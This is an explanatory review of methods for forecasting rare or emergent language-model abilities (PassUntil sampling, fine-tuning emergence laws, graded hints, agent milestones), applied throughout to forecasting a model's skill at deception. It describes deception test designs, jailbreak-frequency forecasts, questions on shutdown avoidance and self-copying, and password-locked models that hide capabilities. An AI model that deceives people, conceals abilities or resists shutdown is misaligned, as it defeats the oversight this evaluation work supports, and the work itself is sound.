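The score estimates the pass rate, the probability that one sampled attempt succeeds. If the model's second success on a question comes on attempt 4,000, the question scores 0.05%. The average over all questions is the model's PassUntil score, PU.

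Small models occasionally succeed at tasks they usually fail. In a pilot with four small open models, most questions in two difficult tasks yielded at least one right answer within 10,000 samples. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) also found many mathematics problems for which correct solutions were rare among 10,000 samples.

Hu and colleagues describe the method's resolution as infinite, but the cap on attempts limits it in practice. A question with no success in 100,000 attempts scores zero, although its true pass rate could be 3 in 100,000.

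A small r saves computation but makes the score unreliable. If the true pass rate is 1 in 1,000 and r is 2, the score is at least double the true rate about a quarter of the time, because two early successes end the sampling. The score also averages about double the true rate, so adding more questions doesn't remove the error. With r = 1, the average is nearly seven times the true rate. The formula (r − 1)/(K − 1) corrects this bias when r is at least 2, though single scores remain noisy.

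### The law for pass rates

The law for pass rates starts from the same assumption as the earlier calculation of exact-match accuracy, that the loss on each token of the right answer is a constant times N^(−a), where N is the number of parameters. Hu and colleagues let the constant differ between tokens but keep the exponent a the same, and they assume that one wording of the answer is much more probable than any other. Multiplying the token probabilities then gives

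PU = e^(−cN^(−a))

where c is the sum of the tokens' constants. Taking logarithms once gives −log PU = cN^(−a), and taking them again gives

log(−log PU) = log c − a·log N

Plotting log(−log PU) against log N should therefore give a straight line with slope −a. A forecaster can fit that line to results from small models and extend it to estimate the size at which PU reaches 50%.

Suppose a model with 0.1 billion parameters passes 1 attempt in 10,000, and one with 0.3 billion passes 1 in 1,000. Their values of −log PU (natural log) are 9.21 and 6.91, so tripling the size multiplies −log PU by 0.75, which gives an exponent *a* of about 0.26. At a pass rate of 50%, −log PU is 0.69, a tenth of the second model's value. Reducing it tenfold requires a model about 6,500 times as large as the second, so the onset would be near 1,950 billion parameters.

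If the second model's true rate is 2 in 1,000, the exponent rises to 0.36 and the onset falls to about 137 billion parameters, a fourteenth of the first forecast. An error of that size is quite likely on a single question with r = 2. If both models' scores are doubled, the forecast is about 630 billion. With only two models, the forecaster also can't tell whether the trend is a straight line.

### How well it predicted a larger model

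Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on computer code and the other on a mixture of code and ordinary text, using about 20 tokens per parameter for each model. They fitted the law to the six sizes from 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the performance of the 2.4-billion-parameter model. Besides HumanEval, they used Date Understanding, which tests reasoning about dates, and Emoji Movie, in which the model names the film represented by a row of emojis.

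They made each forecast twice, once by fitting a single line to the average test score and once by fitting a separate curve to each question and averaging the predictions. The table gives pass rates, with the error relative to the measured rate in brackets.

| Task (model series) | Measured | Forecast from one line | Forecast from a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (1) | 5.990% | 6.550% (+9.3%) | 5.987% (−0.05%) |
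| HumanEval (2) | 4.279% | 5.191% (+21%) | 4.402% (+2.9%) |
| Date Understanding (2) | 0.346% | 0.377% (+9.0%) | 0.352% (+1.7%) |
| Emoji Movie (2) | 0.261% | 0.238% (−8.7%) | 0.311% (+19%) |

Separate curves helped on HumanEval because its problems vary widely in difficulty. As models grew from 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters, the pass rate on one easy problem rose from 0.4% to 80%. On a hard one, it was zero for the three smallest models and reached only 0.8%. An average over the two mostly follows the pass rate on the easy problem, which soon has no room left to rise.

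Some hard problems had too few successes to fit a curve. For these, the researchers predicted the larger model's loss on the reference answer and converted it to a pass rate, using the relationship between loss and pass rate they had found on easier problems. The most accurate forecasts in the table therefore depend partly on log-probability.

The 0.05% error in the paper's abstract is the lowest of eight. It is also partly luck, because even 10,000 attempts at every HumanEval problem would leave a standard error of up to about 0.3% of the measured rate. Fitting each question separately doubled the error on Emoji Movie, the only one of these tasks that the paper describes as a conventional example of emergence.

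None of the measured pass rates is above 6%, and the model whose pass rate was forecast was only 1.6 times as large as the largest model in the fit. These backtests show that pass rates too low for an ordinary test to measure can follow a predictable line, but they don't test the rise to 50%, which a forecast of onset has to predict.

Later studies tested similar laws over wider ranges. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted −log(accuracy) as a power law in training compute on twelve benchmarks. Their forecasts for models with up to 6.7 times the compute were off by 2 percentage points on average. But they excluded models that scored less than 5 percentage points above chance from the fit, the range PassUntil was designed for.

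Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues sampled repeatedly from the Pythia models and tried to predict the performance of the largest, which has 12 billion parameters (*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, 2025). Their forecasts of single-attempt pass rates on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were reliable when the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. The typical error was then about 10% of −log(pass rate), so a true pass rate of 1% would typically be forecast as between 0.6% and 1.6%.

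They also had to add a constant to the law for single attempts. The constant was about 2 on GSM8K, which would keep the pass rate below e^(−2), or about 13.5%, however large the model became. A forecaster who trusted this ceiling would have wrongly concluded that the onset would never come. Models trained since then solve nearly all of these problems, so the ceiling must come from Pythia's training or from the fit.

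### Tasks that speed up with scale

On some tasks, improvement accelerates as models grow, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. They tested eight "unnatural in-context learning" tasks, in which the prompt gives four examples of an odd rule and the model must apply it to a new case, such as turning 2015-10-22 into !10!22!2015!. On five of the eight, the line of log(−log PU) against log N bent downwards instead of staying straight, which indicates accelerating improvement. On the other three, one or both of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, leaving too few points to judge the shape.

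A downward bend is more dangerous for a forecaster than an upward one, because the ability appears at a smaller scale than the straight line predicts. The paper gives two possible explanations.

One is that the tasks require several steps of reasoning. Suppose each step's success rate follows the law with its own constants. The whole task succeeds only if every step does, so the probabilities multiply and their negative logarithms add:

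−log PU = c₁N^(−a₁) + c₂N^(−a₂) + …

Hu and colleagues prove that log(−log PU) then curves the other way, or stays straight if all the exponents are equal. The steps with large exponents improve quickly and produce most of the early gains. Once those steps are nearly perfect, the slowest-improving step limits further gains. Multi-step reasoning can therefore make accuracy jump on an ordinary graph, but it can't explain acceleration on a graph of log(−log PU).

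For example, suppose that the two terms are 6 and 2 for a model with 0.1 billion parameters, and that they fall with exponents of 0.5 and 0.1 as the model grows. A line through the pass rates at 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters forecasts 50% success at about 60 billion. The true onset is about 5,800 billion, because the second step improves slowly. If a deception needs several skills, a straight line may therefore forecast its onset far too early.

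The other explanation is that a model contains several circuits (parts of the network that each carry out a computation), any of which can solve the task. If each circuit's success rate follows the law and the best circuit determines the result, then each circuit has its own straight line on the graph, and the model's curve follows whichever line is lowest at each point. Such a curve can only bend downwards, according to the theorem.

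Suppose −log PU at 0.1 billion parameters is 7 for one circuit and 14 for another, with exponents of 0.2 and 0.5. At that size, the second circuit succeeds less than once in a million attempts, so the first accounts for practically every success. At 1 billion parameters, both succeed about 1.2% of the time, and above that the second succeeds more often. A forecaster who only had models below 1 billion parameters would predict onset at about 10,500 billion, but it would actually come at 41 billion.

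Hu and colleagues fitted a blended version of the two-circuit formula to their results, and it matched better than a straight line. This is weak evidence, because the formula has four adjustable constants to the line's two, and there were at most seven model sizes to fit. They acknowledge that they fitted these curves rather than predicting them. To make a forecast, they would have needed to know the second circuit's constants before that circuit visibly affected the pass rate. Sampling more answers would help only if some of the rare successes came from the second circuit and the evaluator could recognise them.

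### Extrapolating over queries to one model

Repeated sampling can also support forecasts about a single model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) ask how likely a harmful behaviour is to appear once a model receives far more queries than its developer could test. Anthropic's summary for general readers, which has the same title, gives the example of a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals) that might fail thousands of times in testing but work after a million attempts in real use.

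Jones and colleagues first measure each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled response to it shows the behaviour. The highest value among 1,000 queries is an estimate for the one-in-1,000 query. They then convert the ten highest probabilities, p, to −log(−log p), fit a straight line against the logarithm of how rare such queries are, and extend the line to rarer queries. The statistics of extreme values give some reason to expect a straight line, since the largest of many random draws often follows a standard distribution with this property.

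The arithmetic is similar to PassUntil's. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of 0.01% and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1%. Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by 0.75, so the forecast is 0.6% for the worst in 10,000, 2% in 100,000 and 5% in a million.

Jones and colleagues used 900 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself, under system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) that assigned it different jobs and personalities. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method. In the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the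 test sample had pushed that probability above 50%, the average error was 0.14 for their method and 0.18 for the simpler one.

The model never changes in these experiments. More queries make it more likely that one will bring out an ability the model already has, but they don't show what a larger model will be able to do or at what scale the skill will first appear. The result also depends heavily on the model's willingness to comply, since many of the queries were attempts to overcome a refusal. A developer could use the method to estimate how often a finished model will deceive its users, provided that later queries resemble the test sample.

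The number of attempts at the same question is a further variable, which forecasters should keep separate from the other two.

| What increases | What stays fixed | What the forecast gives |
|---|---|---|
| Model size or training compute | The questions, with one attempt at each | A larger model's pass rate |
| Attempts at each question | The model and the questions | The share of questions solved at least once |
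| Number of different queries | The model | The success probability of the worst query |

If a model's pass rate on a question is p, it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Putting a test's average pass rate into this formula gives too high an answer (*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, 2026). In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average, which the formula converts to 96% within ten attempts. The true figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Krajewski and colleagues fit one law with training compute and number of attempts as separate variables, so model size and repeated attempts can each have their own effect.

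### Checking whether a deception worked

PassUntil needs an automatic check, since nobody can read 100,000 attempts to deceive someone. One option is to have the same language model play the target, the person being deceived, for every model tested. For example, the evaluator could give the target a random ten-character password and tell it to share the password only with one named colleague. The tested model passes if the target's reply contains the password, which a computer can check by comparing text. The chance of guessing the password is negligible. The evaluator should also measure how often an honest request works, because a careless target might give the password to anyone.

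Many tests of deception would instead need a judge to decide whether the target now believes something false. Model judges often make the same errors, and adding more judges wouldn't remove those. In Iyengar's analysis of another mathematics test, a third of the wrong answers were accepted as correct by at least six of eight model judges.

False successes matter most when real ones are rare. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used a much larger set of tests to recheck programs that had passed HumanEval's original tests. Of these programs, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Iyengar found that a wrong program's chance of passing the original tests rises with the strength of the model that wrote it, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both results can hold because a weak model writes so few correct programs that,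 even if only 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, they can account for many of its passes.

Such errors can ruin a forecast. In the earlier example, true pass rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 put the onset at 1,950 billion parameters. If the check also wrongly passes 1 in 1,000 failed attempts, the measured rates become about 1.1 and 2 in 1,000. The improvement then looks so slow that the forecast onset exceeds 10^19 parameters. The evaluator has to examine a sample of the passes by hand for every model in the ladder, because the error rate may change from one model to the next.

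Lucky successes cause the same problem even when the check is perfect. Hu and colleagues removed 9 of 50 films from Emoji Movie because titles such as "It" are common words that a model may produce by accident. Pass rates on those films hardly changed with model size.

Small models also mislead people by mistake. Suppose a model should tell a friend which room holds the valuables and send a burglar to a different one. A model that ignores who is asking and names the right room half the time will do both in a quarter of trials. The evaluator can also count how often the model does the reverse, misleading the friend and telling the burglar the right room. Any model that ignores who is asking will produce the two outcomes equally often, so only the surplus of correct trials over reversed ones is evidence of skill.

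### Multiple choice, cost and reluctance

Guessing is also why PassUntil doesn't work on multiple-choice tests. With four options, random guessing succeeds about once in four attempts, which hides the small improvements the method is meant to detect. If guessing never works and the true success rate is 0.1%, about 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Distinguishing a 25.1% success rate from 25% takes about 750,000 attempts, and a small model's tendency to pick the first option, for example, could easily produce a difference that large.

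Forecasters can subtract the chance score before fitting a law. Krajewski and colleagues do so after estimating it from ten very small models, and *Universal scaling law* (2026) includes a similar floor in its formula for accuracy. This helps once models are clearly above chance, but near the floor a small error in the chance score can be larger than the models' improvement. When the answer is a single word, sampling is unnecessary because the word's probability is the pass rate.

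For tasks that do need sampling, running the target can take much of the compute. At a pass rate of 1 in 10,000, two successes take 20,000 attempts on average, so a test of 100 questions takes 2 million. If each attempt is 200 tokens long, a model with 0.1 billion parameters needs about 9 × 10^16 FLOP to generate them all, roughly 6% of the compute Hu and colleagues used to train a model of that size. A 70-billion-parameter target would need about 6 × 10^19 FLOP only to process the messages, around 40 times the small model's training compute. Long conversations would take far more compute.

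Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, reduce the number of samples needed by giving more attempts to the questions that look hardest. They then use the counts of successes and attempts on every question, including those with no success yet, to estimate how pass rates vary across the test. This predicted success over many attempts better than fitting a straight line to a small sample. The method assumes that every question has some chance of success, but a small model may have none on the hardest deception tasks. Hints are another way to get more successes from the same number of samples.

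Pass rates, like log-probabilities, depend on how willing a model is to deceive, so a change in willingness across a model ladder would alter the slope of the line. To limit this effect, the evaluator can use models without post-training and give them all the same explicit instruction to deceive. Reading some of the failed attempts would show whether the model refused, told the truth or lied badly.

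## Making the task easier with hints or fine-tuning

PassUntil gets a score from a weak model by allowing it more attempts. An evaluator can also help the model by training it on examples of the task or showing it part of a solution. A model that would score zero alone may score well above zero with help, and the amount of help it needs indicates how far it is from succeeding unaided. To make a forecast, the evaluator tests small models at several levels of help and fits a formula in which both scale and help raise the score. The evaluator then sets the help to zero in the formula to predict how a larger model will do alone.

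### Fine-tuning moves the onset to weaker models

Snell and colleagues help models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on examples of one task. They measure scale by pretraining loss and describe an emergent task with a bent line:

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the floor score, and E is the elbow, the loss at which scores start to rise. A is the slope of that rise. Lower loss is better, so models with a loss above E stay at the floor. The elbow is therefore the onset for a threshold just above the floor. Forecasting it doesn't give the scale at which models reach 50% or 75%.

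"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" tested OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, including checkpoints (copies saved part-way through training). Performance began to rise at a higher pretraining loss in fine-tuned models than in models that only saw a few worked examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning examples raised that loss further. Models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss performed similarly, so a forecaster can use checkpoints from one training run instead of training models of several sizes.

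The elbow's position follows what the paper calls an emergence law:

E(D) = k·log(D)^a + C

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, a and C are constants. The forecaster replaces E in the bent line with this expression and fits all the constants at once, giving more weight to results from small training sets because they are closer to the unaided case. The forecaster then sets D to the number of worked examples in the ordinary prompt to get the forecast.

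For example, take k = 0.005, a = 2 and C = 1.8, with natural logarithms. The elbow is at a loss of 2.16 with 5,000 training examples, 1.99 with 500, and 1.81 with only the five examples in a prompt. A forecaster whose best model has a loss of 1.95 can observe the first two elbows and extrapolate to the third.

### How far ahead the emergence law worked

Snell and colleagues tested the law on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. They fitted it to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and used the two larger models to find the true elbow. They counted a forecast as a success if it fell within 0.1 nats of that elbow (a nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms).

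| Task | Forecast elbow | 90% interval | True elbow | Extrapolation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.825–1.869 | 1.814 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.813–2.003 | 1.984 | 3.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.781–1.843 | 1.827 | 1.9 |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.712–1.804 | 1.833 | 2.3 |

All four forecasts succeeded when the fit included every small checkpoint. The researchers then removed the latest checkpoints to see how early a forecast could still succeed. The extrapolation factor is the compute of the first model past the elbow divided by the compute of the best model in the earliest successful fit. The factor for GSM8K is generous, because the forecast narrowly failed with three checkpoints removed (an error of 0.11 nats) and succeeded again with four removed (0.04 nats).

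The intervals were too narrow. The true onset came after the 90% interval on MMLU and before it on CoLA. Onset earlier than forecast is the more dangerous mistake when the ability is harmful. The fits were also sensitive to small changes in the data. On CommonsenseQA, removing only the last checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats, which makes the forecast useless when the elbow is at 1.83. Using only one of the two random samples of training examples at each size raised the error to 1.56 with one sample, but only to 0.035 with the other. Before the onset, a forecaster wouldn't know which of these fits to trust.

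In a further experiment, Snell and colleagues forecast an onset that nobody has observed. Meta's LLaMA 2 models almost never solved problems from APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, and even the largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16%. Fine-tuning again moved the elbow, and the researchers extrapolated that the onset without fine-tuning would come at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval of roughly 250 to 500 billion. A different way of estimating the uncertainty widened this interval to between 225 and 830 billion. No larger LLaMA 2 model exists to test the forecast, and the fit used only three model sizes, the minimum needed to fit a bent line.

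The APPS forecast also shows that the 0.1-nat criterion is lenient. It places the onset only about 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model, but that corresponds to a model 4.6 times as large. At that rate, a forecast could be wrong about the model size at onset by a factor of two or three and still count as a success.

An emergence law also applies only to models trained on similar text. Two OpenLLaMA series trained on different data were compared by their loss on the same held-out text. The first series rose above chance on MMLU at a loss of 2.23, and the second at 2.32. Using small models from each series, the law correctly predicted that the second would do so at a higher loss. A developer who changes the training data would need to fine-tune new small models instead of reusing the old law.

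### Hints of adjustable strength

Fine-tuning changes the model, but van Adrichem and colleagues leave it unchanged and vary how much of a solution it receives. The hint level H is zero for the ordinary test and rises as the task gets easier. They used three kinds of hint:

- **Truncation** puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt. At H = 0.3, the model sees the first 30%.
- **Masking** shows the whole solution with a random share of its words hidden. At H = 0.3, 70% of the words are hidden.
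- **Logit mixing** lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token. Logits are the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. The evaluator multiplies the teacher's logits by H and adds them to the tested model's.

For AIME and HLE, a language model rewrote the solutions to remove the final answer, because otherwise a model could copy it. Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level even for models near zero on the ordinary test, and extra help had much the same effect as extra scale. The researchers describe both effects with one formula:

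accuracy = max(F, l + (u − l)·σ(b₁C + b₂H + b₃))

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute or of the number of parameters. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and l and u rescale it to run between a lower and an upper limit. F is a floor, and the b's are constants. Increasing H by 1 has the same effect as increasing C by b₂/b₁, so the law can convert help into an equivalent increase in compute.

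In the simplest case, F and l are 0 and u is 1. Suppose b₁ is 2 and b₂ is 6. Each extra 0.1 of hint then has the same effect as adding 0.3 to C, or doubling the compute. If a model trained with 10^20 FLOP reaches 50% when it sees 80% of the solution, the hint is equivalent to doubling the compute eight times. An unaided model is therefore forecast to reach 50% at about 250 times the compute, or 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Without the hint, the 10^20 FLOP model would score 0.8%.

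This works only if the exchange rate stays the same at every scale. It roughly does in the model families tested, but on the Delphi ladder the largest departures came near the floor, where the smallest models are, and a forecaster who has only weak models relies on that part of the curve.

### The Delphi forecast

Delphi is a series of open models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. On GSM8K, its models scored close to zero without hints until 10^22 FLOP, but when the prompt included half the words of the solution, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upwards scored above 7%.

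Truncation helped the weak models much less. Delphi models below 10^22 FLOP scored at most 12% even with the whole rewritten solution in the prompt, because they couldn't use it. For extrapolations beyond ten times the compute, forecasts were much too low with masking alone and much too high with truncation alone. Their average did well, but the two errors may not cancel on another task.

Logit mixing gave the best forecasts, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the teacher and the solution in the teacher's prompt. Fitted only to models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP, its scaling law predicted the 10^23 FLOP model's accuracy (25.9%) to within 3 percentage points. A standard scaling law, which fits an S-shaped curve to unaided accuracy, gave a forecast 13 points too low when fitted to the same models, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models up to 10^22 FLOP.

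The Delphi forecast extrapolated by a factor of 1,000, far more than the emergence laws achieved, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Snell and colleagues forecast the onset of an ability, whereas the Delphi forecast was for the accuracy of one model of known size. That model also scored below 50%, so the backtest doesn't cover most of the rise in accuracy.

The forecast's accuracy depended on having several training runs at each scale. Van Adrichem and colleagues averaged the results of three models, trained with different random seeds, for every compute budget below 10^23. They made nine forecasts of the largest model, each fitted to a different number of smaller ones, and the mean error was 3.3 points. With one seed per budget, the mean error rose to 10.2 points.

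*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* found that models trained with different seeds form separate clusters, which may explain this, since the clusters could appear at scales well below the one where most seeds succeed. For a dangerous ability, the evaluator should look at the best seed as well as the average, because the developer's one large run could turn out like the best seed.

The researchers also tested four families of post-trained models on AIME and HLE, using the average of the truncation and masking forecasts. Across these families and Delphi, hints reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. The averaged forecast for the largest model was more accurate than the standard law's in 17 of 19 comparisons.

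Some of that improvement comes from how poorly the standard law forecasts when it is fitted only to near-zero scores. From the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it forecast nearly 100% on AIME for the 32-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points. But guessing zero would have been off by only 12 points, so the median overstates how much hints improve on a simple guess.

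### Hints that reveal nothing

Making a test easier doesn't always help with forecasting. Van Adrichem and colleagues show this with a deliberately bad hint, which gives the model the final answer with probability H and otherwise leaves it to work alone. Accuracy is then

H + (1 − H) × unaided accuracy

At H = 0.4, every model that scores zero unaided scores 40%. The curves rise smoothly with H, but they are identical for all these models, so they don't show which model is closest to succeeding. The paper proves that a hint whose effect depends only on the unaided score cannot improve the best possible forecast. A useful hint has to leave some work that a better model is more likely to complete.

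Logit mixing can also fail by effectively giving smaller models a stronger hint. On AIME, small Qwen2.5 models with a moderate hint scored higher than larger ones. A weak model's logits tend to be close together, so adding the teacher's logits easily changes which token ranks first. At H = 1, when the teacher and the model preferred different tokens, the teacher's choice ranked first 51% of the time for the smallest model and 37% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Rescaling the teacher's logits largely restored the expected order and cut the error of the forecast for the largest model from 6.4 to 4.8 points, but the researchers chose this correction after seeing the problem.

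Repeated attempts also fit this framework if each doubling of their number counts as one unit of help. Forecasts from repeated attempts were generally more accurate than those from the standard law but less accurate than those from truncation and masking. Hints can also reduce the number of attempts needed to rank very weak models. With a partial solution, one attempt per problem was about as accurate as five unaided attempts on AIME and six on HLE.

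### Milestones and expert help for agents

Deceiving someone over a long conversation is more like the work of an AI agent, which takes many steps and uses tools, than like solving a mathematics problem. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, 2024) proposes two ways to estimate an agent's success rate on tasks it almost never completes. Both help the agent through the task and then correct the estimate for that help. They measure what a current model can do, but an evaluator could apply them to a series of increasingly large models and extrapolate the results.

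The milestone method divides a task into stages that the agent must pass in a fixed order. The evaluator starts the agent at the beginning of each stage, as if it had completed the earlier ones, and measures how often it passes. Multiplying the rates gives the estimate for the whole task:

P(task) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × …

If a task has three stages and each has a 10% success rate, the whole task succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who runs the whole task 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no successes. If the evaluator instead runs each stage 100 times, they would see about ten successes per stage, and their estimate of the overall rate would typically be off by no more than about half the true value.

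Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked the method's estimates on ten tasks that OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could sometimes complete. When a run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on one task. When only the final answer mattered, it fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the method usually underestimated it. For one calculation about quantities of freon, the method estimated a 56% success rate, but the agent got the right answer 91% of the time.

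The milestone estimate is too low because it leaves out every route to the goal that doesn't follow the milestones. The tasks in this study were chosen to be sequential, which should have favoured the method. The method would probably work less well for deception. An evaluator might expect an agent to win someone's trust, invent a reason and then ask for a password, but the agent might succeed by sending a convincing error message instead.

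The other method, expert best-of-N, doesn't need milestones. At each step the model produces N possible continuations, and the evaluator sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert then picks the first one that would make progress. Picking the i-th continuation counts as supplying log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of information, so the estimated success rate is the product of 1/(i(i + 1)) over all the steps.

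This formula penalises easy steps. Even when the model's most probable continuation is good, i is 1, which halves the estimate. Højmark and colleagues included a trivial task with eight milestones, in which the agent submits 1, doubles it, submits the result and so on. The agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert method estimated 0.4%, the result of eight halvings. Across the ten tasks, the estimates had little correlation with true success rates.

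In a forecast, this error could hide progress. As models improve, their first suggestion is good on more of the steps, but the estimate for an eight-step task can never exceed 0.4%. A forecaster who extrapolated the estimates would conclude that no model would ever succeed reliably. The expert could instead judge all N continuations and record the share that would make progress, though this takes much more of the expert's time. If 12 of 16 would make progress, the estimate for that step would be 75%.

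When an agent fails at every stage of a task, the evaluator can only put an upper limit on its success rate. In one four-stage task from the 2024 evaluation, two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten runs at every stage, and Phuong and colleagues reported an upper limit below 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task in one attempt. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked what the same results imply about repeated attempts. If the success rate at every stage were 8.8%, a model would still fail all forty runs 2.5% of the time, so these results can't rule that rate out.

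Based on the record, if each failure sends the agent back to the start, it could make up to 185 attempts at individual stages before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit falls to 10 attempts if the agent keeps the stages it has passed.

Deception could resemble either case. A target who discovers a lie may stop trusting the agent altogether, but one who only ignores a message may remain partly persuaded. The calculation also assumes that the agent's success rate at each stage, measured from a prepared starting point, is at least as high as it will be in real use, whatever happened in earlier stages. An unusually gullible target would break this assumption by making every stage easier at once.

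### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning reveals an ability the model already has or teaches a new one. On MMLU, they found that changing the number of worked examples in the prompt, or training a prefix to put in front of it, had little effect on the elbow. Changing the model's weights moved the elbow, and a very restricted update moved it about as far as full fine-tuning did.

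*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half the improvement from full fine-tuning. This is hard to explain if the model had to learn the whole skill from the examples. Such a small update could be enough if the ability was already present.

Before training, a model with a hidden ability and a model without it may both score at chance. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose telling them apart by how much information the model takes from the training examples. For each example, the evaluator records the model's loss just before training on it and subtracts the final model's average loss on new examples. The sum of these differences is the excess description length, in bits.

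On a test with two possible answers per question, a model that guesses has a loss of 1 bit per question. If one model's loss drops to 0.1 bits after two examples and stays there, it has absorbed 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 bits. If another model's loss falls steadily to 0.1 bits over 1,000 examples, its loss averages 0.45 bits above that final value, so it has absorbed 1,000 × 0.45 = 450 bits. Both models end up equally good, but only the second appears to have learned most of the skill from the examples.

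*Bits That Count* applied this measure to several model families and types of task, and found that revealing an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level. In many cases, a single example was enough to reach much of a model's maximum performance. The smallest training sets useful for the emergence laws often had a few hundred examples, which suggests that fine-tuning taught the weaker checkpoints something. The comparison is rough because Snell and colleagues didn't measure the information absorbed.

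The meaning of a forecast depends on whether fine-tuning teaches the model a skill or reveals one it already has. If fine-tuning teaches the skill, the emergence law assumes that larger-scale pretraining will teach it too. But if the skill is almost absent from the pretraining text, a model could still learn it quickly from 500 examples, and the forecast onset would then be too early. If fine-tuning reveals the skill, anyone who can fine-tune the model can already use it, and a forecast of when the skill will appear without help gives false reassurance. An evaluator should therefore report the onset both with and without fine-tuning.

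In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide capabilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tested how well different techniques brought out those capabilities. The same approach could check whether these methods work for a deception-relevant ability. An evaluator would fine-tune one model that has the ability hidden behind a password and another that never had it, and check whether the excess description length differs between the two.

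### What a hint would be for deception

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested hints only on mathematics and expert questions. They suggest safety evaluations as future work but did not try any, so their median error of 4.3 points says little about how accurate a forecast for deception would be. Still, it is fairly clear how to adapt the method to a test of belief. For the story about Anna's keys, the worked solution could be:

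1. Anna put the keys in the basket before she left.
2. Someone moved them to the box while she was away.
3. She did not see this, and nobody told her.
4. Her belief about the keys is therefore the same as when she left.

The solution leaves out the answer, "basket". The first half of the solution only restates the facts, which would help a model that loses track of objects, as GPT-4 often did in Hagendorff's second-order problems. If a model also needs the third sentence, it probably has trouble working out what Anna knows. The fourth sentence almost gives the answer away, so it could help all the models equally and reveal little about how they differ.

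Guessing already gives 50% on a test with two options, which is another drawback. Van Adrichem and colleagues left multiple-choice questions out of their HLE test. If the answer is one word, the evaluator could fit the log-odds of the right word at each hint level instead of accuracy. The test also needs matching hints for true-belief stories, or the models may treat any mention of what Anna missed as a signal to name the original location.

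For open conversation, a hint could be the opening of a successful deception, which the tested model has to finish. For agent tasks in general, Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful run. However, the opening may leave the target already willing to reveal the password, so that a model could succeed just by replying "go on". The evaluator can check for this by having a simple program send that reply after every opening and discarding any opening after which the program succeeds.

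Hints can also change how willing a model is to deceive. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of the deceptions it attempts but attempts one in only 10% of trials, so its overall success rate is 3%. A hint that shows the start of a lie might raise the attempt rate to 90% and the overall success rate to 27% without making the model any more skilled. This would appear in the joint law as a large gain from the hint. As with repeated sampling, the evaluator could reduce this problem by giving the model a fixed instruction to deceive at every hint level, including zero.

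Another option is to start from a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes prompting such a model, which developers can reuse to evaluate many capabilities, from fine-tuning a model on the particular dangerous task. Hints would suit a helpful-only model because evaluators could vary the hint level without changing the model's weights or how readily it complies.

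Fine-tuning on examples of deception is a riskier way to measure ability. A model trained on several hundred successful lies would learn that lying is expected, along with any shortcut in the examples. On Hagendorff's second-order problems, for instance, it could learn to always name the room with the valuables without reasoning about the burglar. Mixing in first-order problems would remove this shortcut.

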